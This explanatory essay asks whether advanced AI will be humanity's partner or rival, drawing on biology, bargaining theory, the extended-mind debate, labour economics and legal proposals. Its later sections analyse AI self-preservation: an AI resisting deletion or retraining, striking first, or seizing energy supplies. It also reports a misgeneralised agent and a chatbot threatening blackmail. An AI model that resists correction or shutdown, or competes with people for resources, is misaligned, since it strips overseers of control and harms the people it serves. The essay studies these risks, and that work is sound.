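# Will advanced AI be humanity's partner or its rival?

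## What it means for humans and AI to be partners or rivals

In a partnership, people and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems each do better than they would without the other. AI extends what people can do, and people supply what AI needs to run and improve. In a rivalry, the two compete for limited resources or for control of decisions, and what one side gains the other loses. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have written about which outcome is more likely, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

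People and AI already work as partners. A programmer types half a function, an AI system proposes the rest, and the programmer accepts, changes or rejects it. In this arrangement the AI is a co-pilot, which proposes or assists while a person directs the work and decides what to accept. Some research papers are now produced in much the same way. Mohseni (2026) reports using Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, for literature review, mathematical analysis and drafting, while directing and evaluating its contributions. The resulting paper, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that such partnerships will not last as AI grows more capable unless AI cares about people.

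AI could become humanity's rival through economic competition, without violence or lawbreaking. Suppose AI systems run whole firms, from purchasing to sales, and those firms can earn more from a hectare of land or a megawatt of power than any household or human business can. They would outbid everyone else for both. Farmland would be turned into data centers, electricity bills would rise, and people would have to get by on what remained.

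### Mutualists, parasites and competitors

Much of the vocabulary for these relationships comes from biology. In the late nineteenth century, the German mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as the persistent living together of unrelated organisms, whatever its effect on them. Biologists later sorted symbioses by their effect on each partner's fitness (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024, *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research*). Mutualism raises the fitness of both partners. Commensalism benefits one and leaves the other unaffected, and parasitism benefits one at the other's expense. Ecologists add competition, which harms both because each uses up something scarce that the other needs.

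"Symbiosis" therefore covers bad relationships as well as good ones. *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* strongly discourages using it as a synonym for mutualism. Writers on AI nearly always use it to mean mutualism anyway, and have since the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote of "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960.

Mutualism between people and AI would be an exchange. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) suggests that people might get memory, prediction, search, coordination and physical help, while AI systems might get data, energy, maintenance, evaluation and legal permission to operate. Examples of commensalism are harder to find. An AI population would gain from humanity without harming it if it ran on sunlight falling on empty desert and had learned from books whose authors lost no sales as a result.

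*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes how a chatbot could become parasitic. In its scenario, a person can answer a question by investigating the world, which takes effort, or by asking a chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. Each question gives the chatbot more information about the person and their surroundings. Each skipped investigation leaves the person a little worse at investigating, so they take the next question to the chatbot too. Eventually, the chatbot has gained information and the person can no longer manage without it. The paper then simulates the person, chatbot and environment as players in a game and measures how tightly the person and chatbot become coupled. The simulation involved no human users, and the loss of skill comes from the scenario that motivates it rather than from its results, so the paper shows that parasitism is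 a coherent possibility but not that chatbots have this effect. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a related worry, "reverse adaption", in which a person's surroundings exploit human reward mechanisms and draw out behavior that serves the person badly, instead of tools adapting to people.

The AI-run firms that buy up the land are an example of competition. Strictly, competition hurts these firms too, since human bidders push up their costs. "Rivalry" is a more useful word for the general worry because it covers any relationship in which one side's gain in resources or control is the other's loss, whether or not the side that gains is also harmed.

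A relationship can move from one of these classes to another. *Ecological theory of mutualism*, a review of population models, describes how the net effect of an interaction can shift between mutualism and parasitism or competition as its benefits and drawbacks change. One of the models it covers concerns plants and the fungi on their roots in soils of differing fertility. In poor soil, a plant can gain more from the nutrients a fungus delivers than it loses by giving the fungus sugar, but in rich soil it may be giving up sugar for nutrients it could get by itself. A person's relationship with AI could change in the same way if one came to need less of what the other supplies, even if the goals of both stayed the same.

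Domestication is an unequal form of mutualism. Mohseni uses the archaeologist Melinda Zeder's definition, in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Scholars still dispute whether control belongs in the definition (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*), but control is what matters for people and AI, because the weaker partner survives on the stronger one's terms. Horses in the United States did well while farms and cities depended on their labor. Mohseni notes that after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, most of the horse and mule population disappeared.

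### How a fair-looking bargain can leave people worse off

A relationship is mutualistic if it leaves each party better off than its no-interaction baseline, meaning what it would have if the other did not exist. Bargaining guarantees each party only that it will do no worse than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the talks broke down, because it can refuse any worse deal. The disagreement point need not match the no-interaction baseline. Mohseni builds a full bargaining model on this difference, but a small made-up example is enough to show it.

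Suppose that people live on 100 units of goods a year before AI, and that an AI economy without people would produce 300. Together the two can produce 420, so any split that gives people more than 100 and less than 120 is a mutualism. If the two sides fail to agree, people keep only 40 instead of returning to 100, because the AI is still there, buying land and power. The AI can manage without people, so it still has 300. Cooperation therefore produces 80 more than failure (420 minus 340). If the two sides divide that gain equally, each gets 40 more than it would have had without an agreement, which leaves people with 80 and the AI with 340.

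| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| If the other did not exist (no-interaction baseline) | 100 | 300 |
| If bargaining fails (disagreement point) | 40 | 300 |
| Agreement with the gain split equally | 80 | 340 |

Both sides have good reason to sign, since people get 80 rather than 40 and the AI gets 340 rather than 300. Nothing is wasted and nobody fights. But people had 100 before AI existed, so this peaceful agreement is parasitism by the biologist's test.

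The economy is large enough to give people a better outcome, but their share depends on what they would keep if talks failed. If they could keep their full 100, the gain from agreement would be only 20, and an equal split would leave them with 110. If they could keep 80, an equal split would leave them with the 100 they started with. Their share also depends on bargaining power. In the original example, an AI that captured nine-tenths of the gain would leave people with 48.

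People could fall from 100 to 40 without a war, by losing land, energy and materials to a higher bidder. Mohseni also grants that if an AI could get everything it wants without touching anything people have, their disagreement point would stay at their baseline. The baseline is only one standard, and someone who cares about fair shares might object to people getting 110 units out of 420, even though that is more than they had before AI.

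### What makes an AI system a rival

An AI system can be a rival without hating anyone or feeling anything, as long as its behavior reliably pursues ends that conflict with people's. Similarly, a company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse harms the frogs without bearing them any ill will. Mohseni attributes preferences to AI systems based on what they reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, also defines the capabilities that could lead people to lose control of AI by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumptions about consciousness.

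An AI can pursue an end without having a mind, as an experiment described in the report shows. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. It still navigated competently, but toward something its trainers did not want, and that reliability distinguishes a conflicting end from a mistake. The reverse also occurs. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, but threatening text by itself takes no resources or control from anyone.

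The report calls both kinds of behavior misalignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behavior serves human interests or intentions. The report allows for these to be the interests or intentions of developers, users, particular communities, or society as a whole, and a system can serve one of these groups while working against another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) leaves intentions out of its definition. It calls a running copy of an AI aligned when the copy spends some of its resources on a service to people, and self-directed when the copy spends everything on its own replication.

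An AI rival is different from a person who uses AI against other people. In the example of the firms that buy up the land, if the human owners collect the profits and could tell the systems to stop, the contest is between the owners and everyone else, and AI is the owners' tool. In Mohseni's model, when AI is a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it. If the systems would keep buying against the wishes of every owner, the rival is the AI. The two situations can look identical to a neighboring farmer, but they call for different remedies. Better training might fix a misaligned system, but it wouldn't help if the system is already doing what its owner wants.

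People need oversight to tell whether an AI system is a partner or a rival, and to act on the answer. Oversight is the ability of people, inside or outside the company that developed a system, to see what it does and to correct or stop it. This is simplest with a co-pilot, because a person sees every suggestion it makes. It is harder with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little direction along the way.

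By late 2026, the strongest AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an evaluation organization, measures such progress in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by estimating how long a human expert needs for each task, then fitting a curve that relates that time to an agent's chance of success. The length of task that agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the February 2026 safety report. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's account of running roughly 10,000 agents at once, in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They also had AI models check and extend their own mathematics and derive several of their results. All these systems still run on chips, power and data that depend on human work.

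### Butler's conjecture

People have long asked how much comfort to take from that dependence. In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the future novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and that people would then be to them what the horse and the dog are to people. He thought people might well be better off. He wrote that it was reasonable to suppose "that the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on animals. Machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and help make new ones.

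Butler saw that this reasoning could fail. Machines would need people only until they could reproduce on their own, and he suspected that people would be eager to make that possible. His letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. The comparison with horses is also less reassuring now, because their numbers fell once people no longer needed their work, even though people had treated them kindly.

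Lo and Zhao find that the conjecture holds only under certain conditions, and that it has a gap that would remain even if machines never learned to reproduce on their own. If some AI systems help people, people become better able to support AI, but systems that contributed nothing may share in that support. The helpful systems then lose ground to the rest because they have given something up for everyone's benefit. Dependence on people favors kind AI systems only if people direct their support to the systems that treat them well, and only for as long as those systems need it.

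Current views divide along similar lines. Some writers expect people to keep their bargaining power because they will stay useful to AI. Others expect AI to remain subordinate however capable it becomes, or trust in laws that bind both sides. A third group thinks the outcome depends on whether AI cares about people. Evidence could at least partly settle whether a person still improves the result when working with a strong AI, how long AI will need human labor and institutions, whether competition among AI systems rewards the helpful ones, and whether today's systems already act against the people they serve. Whether people should keep making decisions that AI can make better is partly a question of values. Who oversees AI also matters, since a handful of companies build the most capable systems. That concentration might make the systems easier to oversee, or it might leave almost nobody able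 to oversee them.

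## The case for AI as an extension of human abilities

A machine that takes over the drudgery in intellectual work leaves a person more time to think. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, came to this idea by recording what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, through tasks such as searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he needed to compare six sets of results on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take. He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical.

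He based his division of labor on this record. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data and do the routine work between decisions. They might also recognize patterns or suggest a diagnosis, but in a clearly secondary role.

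Licklider thought of human-computer symbiosis as more than an extension of the person. With older machines, the operator supplied all the initiative and direction, and the machine merely extended an arm or an eye. At the opposite extreme were what he suggested calling "humanly extended machines", systems that engineers had hoped to automate completely, in which people did whatever was left over. Symbiosis lay between the two, and he doubted that it would last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking one day. A study group advising the Air Force had estimated that machines would be capable of militarily significant thinking by about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

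His figure of 85 percent also implies a limit on the speedup. If a computer had done all his preparation instantly, he would have finished the same work in 15 percent of the time, a little under seven times as fast. A better computer could not have made him any faster unless it also took over some of the remaining work.

Tools can do more than speed up work, however. The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to help people understand situations that had been too complex for them and solve problems that had seemed insoluble. The term "augmentation" now usually means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect makes every design choice, such as digging into a hillside, raising walls and moving the whole structure five feet. The computer redraws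 the view after each change and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with their tools, language and methods. He proposed starting with programming, because better programmers could build better tools, which would make the next improvement easier. A person with better tools does improve, which is a good answer to anyone who treats human ability as fixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026), for example, contrasts AI abilities that improve within months with a human baseline that does not improve at all. But if the tool is AI, nearly all the improvement may come from the AI, and the pair can get better every year while the person's share of the work shrinks.

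### Can a tool become part of a mind?

Some philosophers go further and argue that a good enough tool is part of the person's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the example of Tetris, a video game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into slots. Turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, it would seem natural to call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

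Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides her.

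Four features make this case persuasive to them:

1. Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. He consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there.

They think the fourth requirement is arguable, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

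A chatbot that a company owns and updates meets the requirements less well than the notebook does. A devoted user could meet the first requirement. Access is easy too, at least until the company raises its price or closes the account. A short outage wouldn't matter, because Inga keeps her beliefs when she is asleep. The third requirement is harder to meet. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often sound very confident when they are wrong, so a sensible user checks their answers. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". By this standard, a careless user has a better claim to an extended mind than a careful one, which makes the standard a poor guide to how people should use AI.

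The company's control matters most for the fourth requirement. Otto wrote his own entries, but no user has endorsed the answers a chatbot will give next month, and an update can change them overnight. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone had tampered with his notebook. They argue that the mere possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify the notebook, because a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too. But companies routinely replace their models. The case is much stronger for a person's own notes in a file that nobody else can alter. Clark and Chalmers expected some computer files to qualify as part of the mind, but thought the Internet probably would not.

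If a chatbot did qualify as part of its user's mind, the company that owns it would have a greater responsibility to that user. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Changing the chatbot without the user's consent would then be roughly like performing surgery without consent.

Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from the researchers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, because it doesn't require people to automatically accept what the AI produces. But people may still lose the abilities they extend. Calculators offer an encouraging precedent, since two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using them improved students' skills. A study of colonoscopy is less encouraging. After AI assistance became routine, experienced doctors found growths called adenomas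 in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. However, the patients differed between the two periods, the study covered only nineteen doctors, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues regard the matter as unsettled. They suggest that generative AI might differ from a calculator because it composes the thought itself rather than only doing the sums.

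### How a co-pilot divides the work

How partners work together can matter as much as their ability. In freestyle chess, where teams combine people and computers, the winners were those with the best methods of collaboration, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*. With an AI co-pilot, much depends on who starts the task, who proposes, who checks and who can undo the result.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop has to write code that gives returning customers 10 percent off everything except gift cards. She could use AI in three ways.

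| | Inline suggestions | Conversation | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | She begins typing, and a suggestion appears unasked | She asks a chatbot for the code | She assigns the task, and the agent starts each later step |
| Who proposes? | The AI offers the next few lines | The AI offers the whole rule and revises it when she objects | The AI makes a plan and carries it out across many files |
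| Who checks? | She reads each suggestion as it appears | She reads and tests the code before using it | The agent runs tests, and she reviews the finished work |
| Who can undo? | She can, with a keystroke | She can, by discarding the code | She can restore the old code, but not reverse everything the agent has done |

Suppose the AI forgets about the gift cards. With inline suggestions, she has a good chance of noticing, because she is thinking through the rule as she types. In a conversation, she has to spot that something is missing from forty lines she did not write. With an agent, the error can also get past the tests, because an agent that misunderstood the rule may have written tests with the same misunderstanding. She might first hear of the problem from the accounts department. She could restore the old code in a minute, but the shop would already have sold a few hundred gift cards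 at a loss.

The agent saves her the most time because it leaves her the fewest decisions. She might accept or reject thirty inline suggestions in an afternoon, but approve an agent's work only once. She can regain some control by having the agent work on a copy of the shop and publish nothing until she agrees. She can then still undo mistakes, though she has to find them first.

Even the simplest use of AI can blur whose idea something was. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined "midtended" for work that falls between what a person creates by directing it from within and what comes from processes that extend outside the person. A good candidate is a line of code that a programmer begins and an AI finishes with an inline suggestion. An hour later, she may not remember what she had been going to write.

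It can also be unclear whether an AI system is extending a mind or being extended itself. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) applied the notebook argument to generative AI by asking whether an AI system could have an extended mind of its own. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. For each question, an app searches 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. The passages resemble Otto's notebook, but the paper concludes that Digital Andy probably does not qualify, because Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app looks up the passages for the language model. Newer models that decide when to search would avoid this objection. Smart, Clowes and Clark disagreed about how much it matters who triggers the search.

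If it matters which side turns to the other, the programmer's position changes when she moves from a chatbot to an agent. She consults the chatbot when she wants help, as Otto consults his notebook. The agent consults her when it needs approval, which makes her look like an outside resource in the agent's work, close to the human role in Licklider's humanly extended machine. She is still more than a resource as long as she chose the task and can cancel it, but if she approves whatever the agent sends her, little of that difference remains.

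### Will people stay needed?

People who contribute something essential to a partnership with AI also gain power from it. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that AI which complements people leaves them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what it produces. AI that imitates people replaces them, and they come to depend on whoever controls it. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks both kinds of AI can be enormously beneficial, but he expects more value from the complementary kind because it makes new products and services possible. He also thinks business executives, technologists and policymakers have excessive incentives to pursue automation instead.

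This may be the best practical argument for building AI as an extension of people, since it gives them a reason to care about the design even if an imitation would be just as productive. Its weak point is the distinction between extending people and imitating them, which *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls vague, undertested and only weakly justified by economic history. The online shop shows the problem. If a co-pilot makes ten programmers twice as productive, the same tool lets all ten keep their jobs when the shop wants twice as much software, but leaves work for only five when it wants the same amount as before.

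Augmentation also doesn't guarantee bargaining power. It means that a person does more with AI than without it, but an employer will compare the person using AI with the AI working alone. A programmer could do ten times as much as before and still add nothing to what an agent would have done without her. She has bargaining power only if she and the AI together outperform the AI alone by enough to cover her pay. Experiments on human-AI teams can test whether they do.

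The critics also object that the Turing trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. Voters could in principle decide how a technology is used and who profits from it, even if none of them were needed to run it. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Jeff Bezos's reinvention of the bookstore, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power.

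Democratic control may depend on people being needed. Ball (2026) points out in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that rulers have always relied on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes. If machines filled all three roles, a government could manage without the cooperation of most of its people, even if it still held elections. This suggests that citizens who want to decide how AI is governed should do so while the government still needs their labor.

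Ball's post appeared on a blog run by OpenAI, a leading AI developer, but the views are his own. He wants individuals to have broad access to AI and control over almost all aspects of the tools they use. He also wants no company or small group of companies to control the economy. Other developers have expressed similar ideals. Meta has promised "personal superintelligence" that helps each person pursue their own goals, and Microsoft has promised "humanist superintelligence" that stays in the service of people.

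Companies that describe their AI products as extensions of the customer have a commercial interest in doing so. This is a reason to examine what customers can actually control, though it doesn't make the ideal wrong. If an assistant were an extension of its user, the user could refuse an update, take their records to a competitor and find out whether the assistant favored the company's own products.

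### Will people stay in charge?

Mohseni cites a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun says that AI systems will remain subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. If he is right, people could stay in charge even if they were no longer needed for any of the work.

This argument has some merit, because being good at achieving goals is different from choosing them. A mayor, for example, can direct engineers who know far more about bridges than she does. Licklider also expected people to set the goals, but added "at least in the early years".

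The main difficulty is that people may fail to give an AI the goal they have in mind. This happened with the AI that ignored a coin and went to the coin's old location, even though its trainers knew exactly what they wanted. Mohseni notes that an AI with no goals of its own would have to be perfectly aligned with at least some group of people. LeCun's argument therefore assumes much that people worried about AI doubt. A mayor can dismiss an engineer who builds the wrong bridge, but people can correct an AI only if they notice the error and can still stop the system.

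Even an obedient AI may extend only its owner. A landlord's AI that faithfully pursues the highest possible rents does nothing for the tenants.

### Joining brains to computers

If people risk falling behind AI, they could merge with it. *Instrumental succession* argues that this merger has already begun, because language models consist of patterns drawn from human thought and use human concepts to reason. It imagines later hybrids of humans and AI with almost any combination of traits, but acknowledges that a few powerful people and organizations are setting the terms of the merger, often without much deliberation. Shared concepts are also a weak guarantee of shared interests, since even a swindler shares a language with his victim.

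A physical connection between brain and machine would be a more literal merger. Clark and Chalmers imagine people plugging extra memory modules into their brains, and argue that a module would be as much a part of someone's thinking as if it had always been there. Such a connection could also relieve a bottleneck Engelbart described, which is that people take in information only through their senses and act on the world only through their muscles.

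But the brain would still need time to think. Suppose that a third of the work Licklider kept for himself was reading and typing, and that an implant made both instantaneous. He would then need 10 percent of his original time instead of 15, which would make him ten times as fast as he was without a computer, up from nearly seven. To go much faster, he would have to let the machine make some of his judgments. A merged person competing with AI systems that have no human part to wait for would be under constant pressure to do so.

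In 1960, Licklider proposed sharing each computer among many people because computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. With AI agents, one person can now supervise many machines, and the main limit is that person's attention. A faster connection would help the person read the agents' reports, but would help less with deciding whether to believe them.

An implant would also make it harder to escape a company's control. People who dislike an update to a chatbot can switch to another one, but they may need surgery to remove a memory module, and by then they may rely on it for memories they no longer keep anywhere else.

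## The case that trade and law keep humans and AI on good terms

AI systems might not have to be extensions of people, or even obey them, for both sides to do well. A baker and a customer want different things and neither takes orders from the other, but both would rather trade than not. If advanced AI systems have their own goals, people could deal with them in much the same way, by paying them for goods and services and going to court when a deal goes wrong. This approach is less demanding for developers than LeCun's view, because nobody has to give an AI exactly the right goals. But people would still need something to sell, or at least need to keep what they own.

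### Paid work for people who are worse at everything

People could have something to sell even if AI were better at every job. The economics writer Noah Smith bases this claim on comparative advantage, which economists first used to explain trade between countries. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) imagines a venture capitalist who is better than his secretary at both making deals and typing. He employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals, and the secretary gives up less by doing it.

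The full essay, which Smith (2026) reposted with clarifications, applies the same reasoning to AI. In its example, one unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor can produce $200 an hour in medicine or $50 in engineering. Using the computing for medicine would therefore give up $2,000 to gain $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200 in an hour. If they swap jobs, they produce $1,050.

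The doctor has a job because AI needs computing power, which is limited at any given time, while human brains and muscles use none. Smith argues that this makes plentiful, well-paid jobs possible, perhaps even likely, but not guaranteed.

### What happens to wages as computing grows

The most the doctor can charge for an appointment falls if companies build much more computing. They put it to its most valuable uses first, so each new unit does something less valuable and the price of a unit drops. The AI is five times as productive as the doctor, so it can match her appointment with a fifth of a unit, and she can't charge more than that fifth costs.

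| Price of one unit of computing | Cost of the computing that would replace her for an hour | Most she can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |

At first the competition doesn't affect her, because replacing her would cost twice what her appointment is worth. Once computing costs less than $1,000 a unit, her pay falls along with its price. In the last row of the table she still has work, but she earns a tenth of what she used to.

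In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a general version of this limit. The chapter assumes that people know how to do all valuable work with computing, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of computing grows without end. In the long run, a worker then earns at most the cost of the computing needed to replace her.

Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because the essential parts of an economy have to grow together. If AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine, engineering would expand every year while medicine stood still. Eventually, extra computing power would do more good in medicine than in engineering. Similarly, when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country may make both goods, and its costs then set the price of each. Restrepo thinks people might keep some jobs that the economy can grow without, possibly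 in hospitality or live performance. Those jobs would pay less than the cost of automating them, since otherwise someone would automate them.

Wages don't fall to zero in Restrepo's model, because computing always has some other use and so always has a price. Smith argues that this price has no ceiling, since a richer society keeps finding more valuable things for AI to do. In Restrepo's basic model the price levels off, but it would keep rising, and wages would rise with it, if AI also did scientific research that made each unit of computing more productive. Labor's share of income would still shrink toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

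People can earn a good living from a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo uses a thought experiment about a zone where nobody uses AI to show that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as in an economy without it. People in the zone could produce whatever they produced before, so employers outside would have to pay them at least as much in total. But the argument fails if the AI economy outbids the zone for the land and energy it needs. People can then end up with less than they had before AI, as in the earlier bargaining example. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of such resources.

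Korinek and Suh (2024) are gloomier about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking over time. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest human task, wages collapse once machines can do it, however much people save and invest. Shortages of things like minerals can make the collapse worse.

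These results conflict less than they appear to because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing. Korinek and Suh start with an economy where machines already do some of the work, which makes the people who do the rest more valuable, and then remove that advantage. Today's workers already have that advantage, so Restrepo's guarantee doesn't rule out a large fall from present wages.

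Korinek and Suh also consider whether society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people even when machines could do them, as it might with priests and judges. This protection would depend on a collective choice rather than on people's usefulness to AI, so it would last only as long as people could enforce it.

### When AI and people need the same things

Smith makes an exception for energy. People can live without computing, but both people and AI need energy. If building and running more computers mainly required more energy, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Comparative advantage would still hold, but it guarantees only that people can do some useful work, not that the work will pay enough to live on. The doctor would starve despite having a job if an hour's work paid $20 and staying alive cost $30 for each hour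 worked.

As precedents, Smith mentions that farming businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and that growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He doubts that AI will go the same way. Chip factories have become exponentially more expensive while energy prices have barely changed, which suggests that energy isn't the main limit on computing. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. In his 2026 clarifications, he says the essay can be read as a case for laws that stop data centers from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. People who rely on such laws depend on political power as well as on trade.

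### Giving AI systems the right to trade

Wages matter only if both sides prefer trading to fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law pushes them toward fighting. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at will and has a strong incentive to do so if it spends resources on goals of its own. A system capable enough to see this coming has an incentive to resist. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, represent the situation with made-up payoffs:

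| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, as well as violence. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. This situation is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of the payoffs, rather than their exact size.

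Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can. A legal right not to be deleted would help only if the AI believed people would keep honoring it, even though doing so would be a burden on them every year. A peace contract wouldn't be useful either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make small, ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and a court could hold either side to the deal. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have these rights, though nobody thinks they have feelings. In the example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

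That calculation gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still worth more. With these numbers, the reduction must be less than 0.06 percent per trade for peace to be worth more. Partners who trade many times a day could easily stay below that, and bigger gains from each trade would help. But a risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so an AI that expects to stop needing people soon has less reason to keep the peace.

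Even when trade is worth more than victory, a side that expects an attack does better to attack first than to be caught unprepared. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights for AIs would signal that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict between countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is decent evidence about people, but it may not apply to AIs, which could copy themselves and might stop needing people.

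Salib and Goldstein exclude the AI systems for which that matters most, those so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans" and would risk nothing by attacking. Rights would not change what such systems do. They argue that an AI could be far more capable than people without being that powerful. Suppose an AI's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and it is short of computing power. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling a robot would use computing power that could have found more primes. If it were short of energy instead, it would do best to take the world's power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". They think a very capable AI might solve its energy problem with fusion reactors. But it might also solve its computing problem, and Restrepo's limit would then apply to whatever it paid the people maintaining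 its servers.

The rights could also help an AI stop needing people. A system that can earn money can buy more computing, and perhaps weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also fine systems that tried to gain power in forbidden ways, which is possible once an AI has property to lose. They argue that the rights would at worst delay a conflict that was otherwise almost certain, though they admit that people might lose the delayed conflict more badly. This defense relies on their table. If people and AI would have left each other alone anyway, the rights could create a new danger.

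The proposal also conflicts with Smith's optimism, which assumes that people own the AI and so receive its profits. One of his worries is that AI will demand ownership of itself. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own some of what they earn. That might make people safer, but it would leave them less of the new wealth to live on.

### Law instead of shared values

People could also live well without selling anything, as retired people do. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued, in Mohseni's summary, that a law that all sides accept matters more than shared values, and that people could then live on retirement income from what they own. This argument is appealing because nobody knows how to check what an AI values, and people deal safely every day with strangers whose values they don't know.

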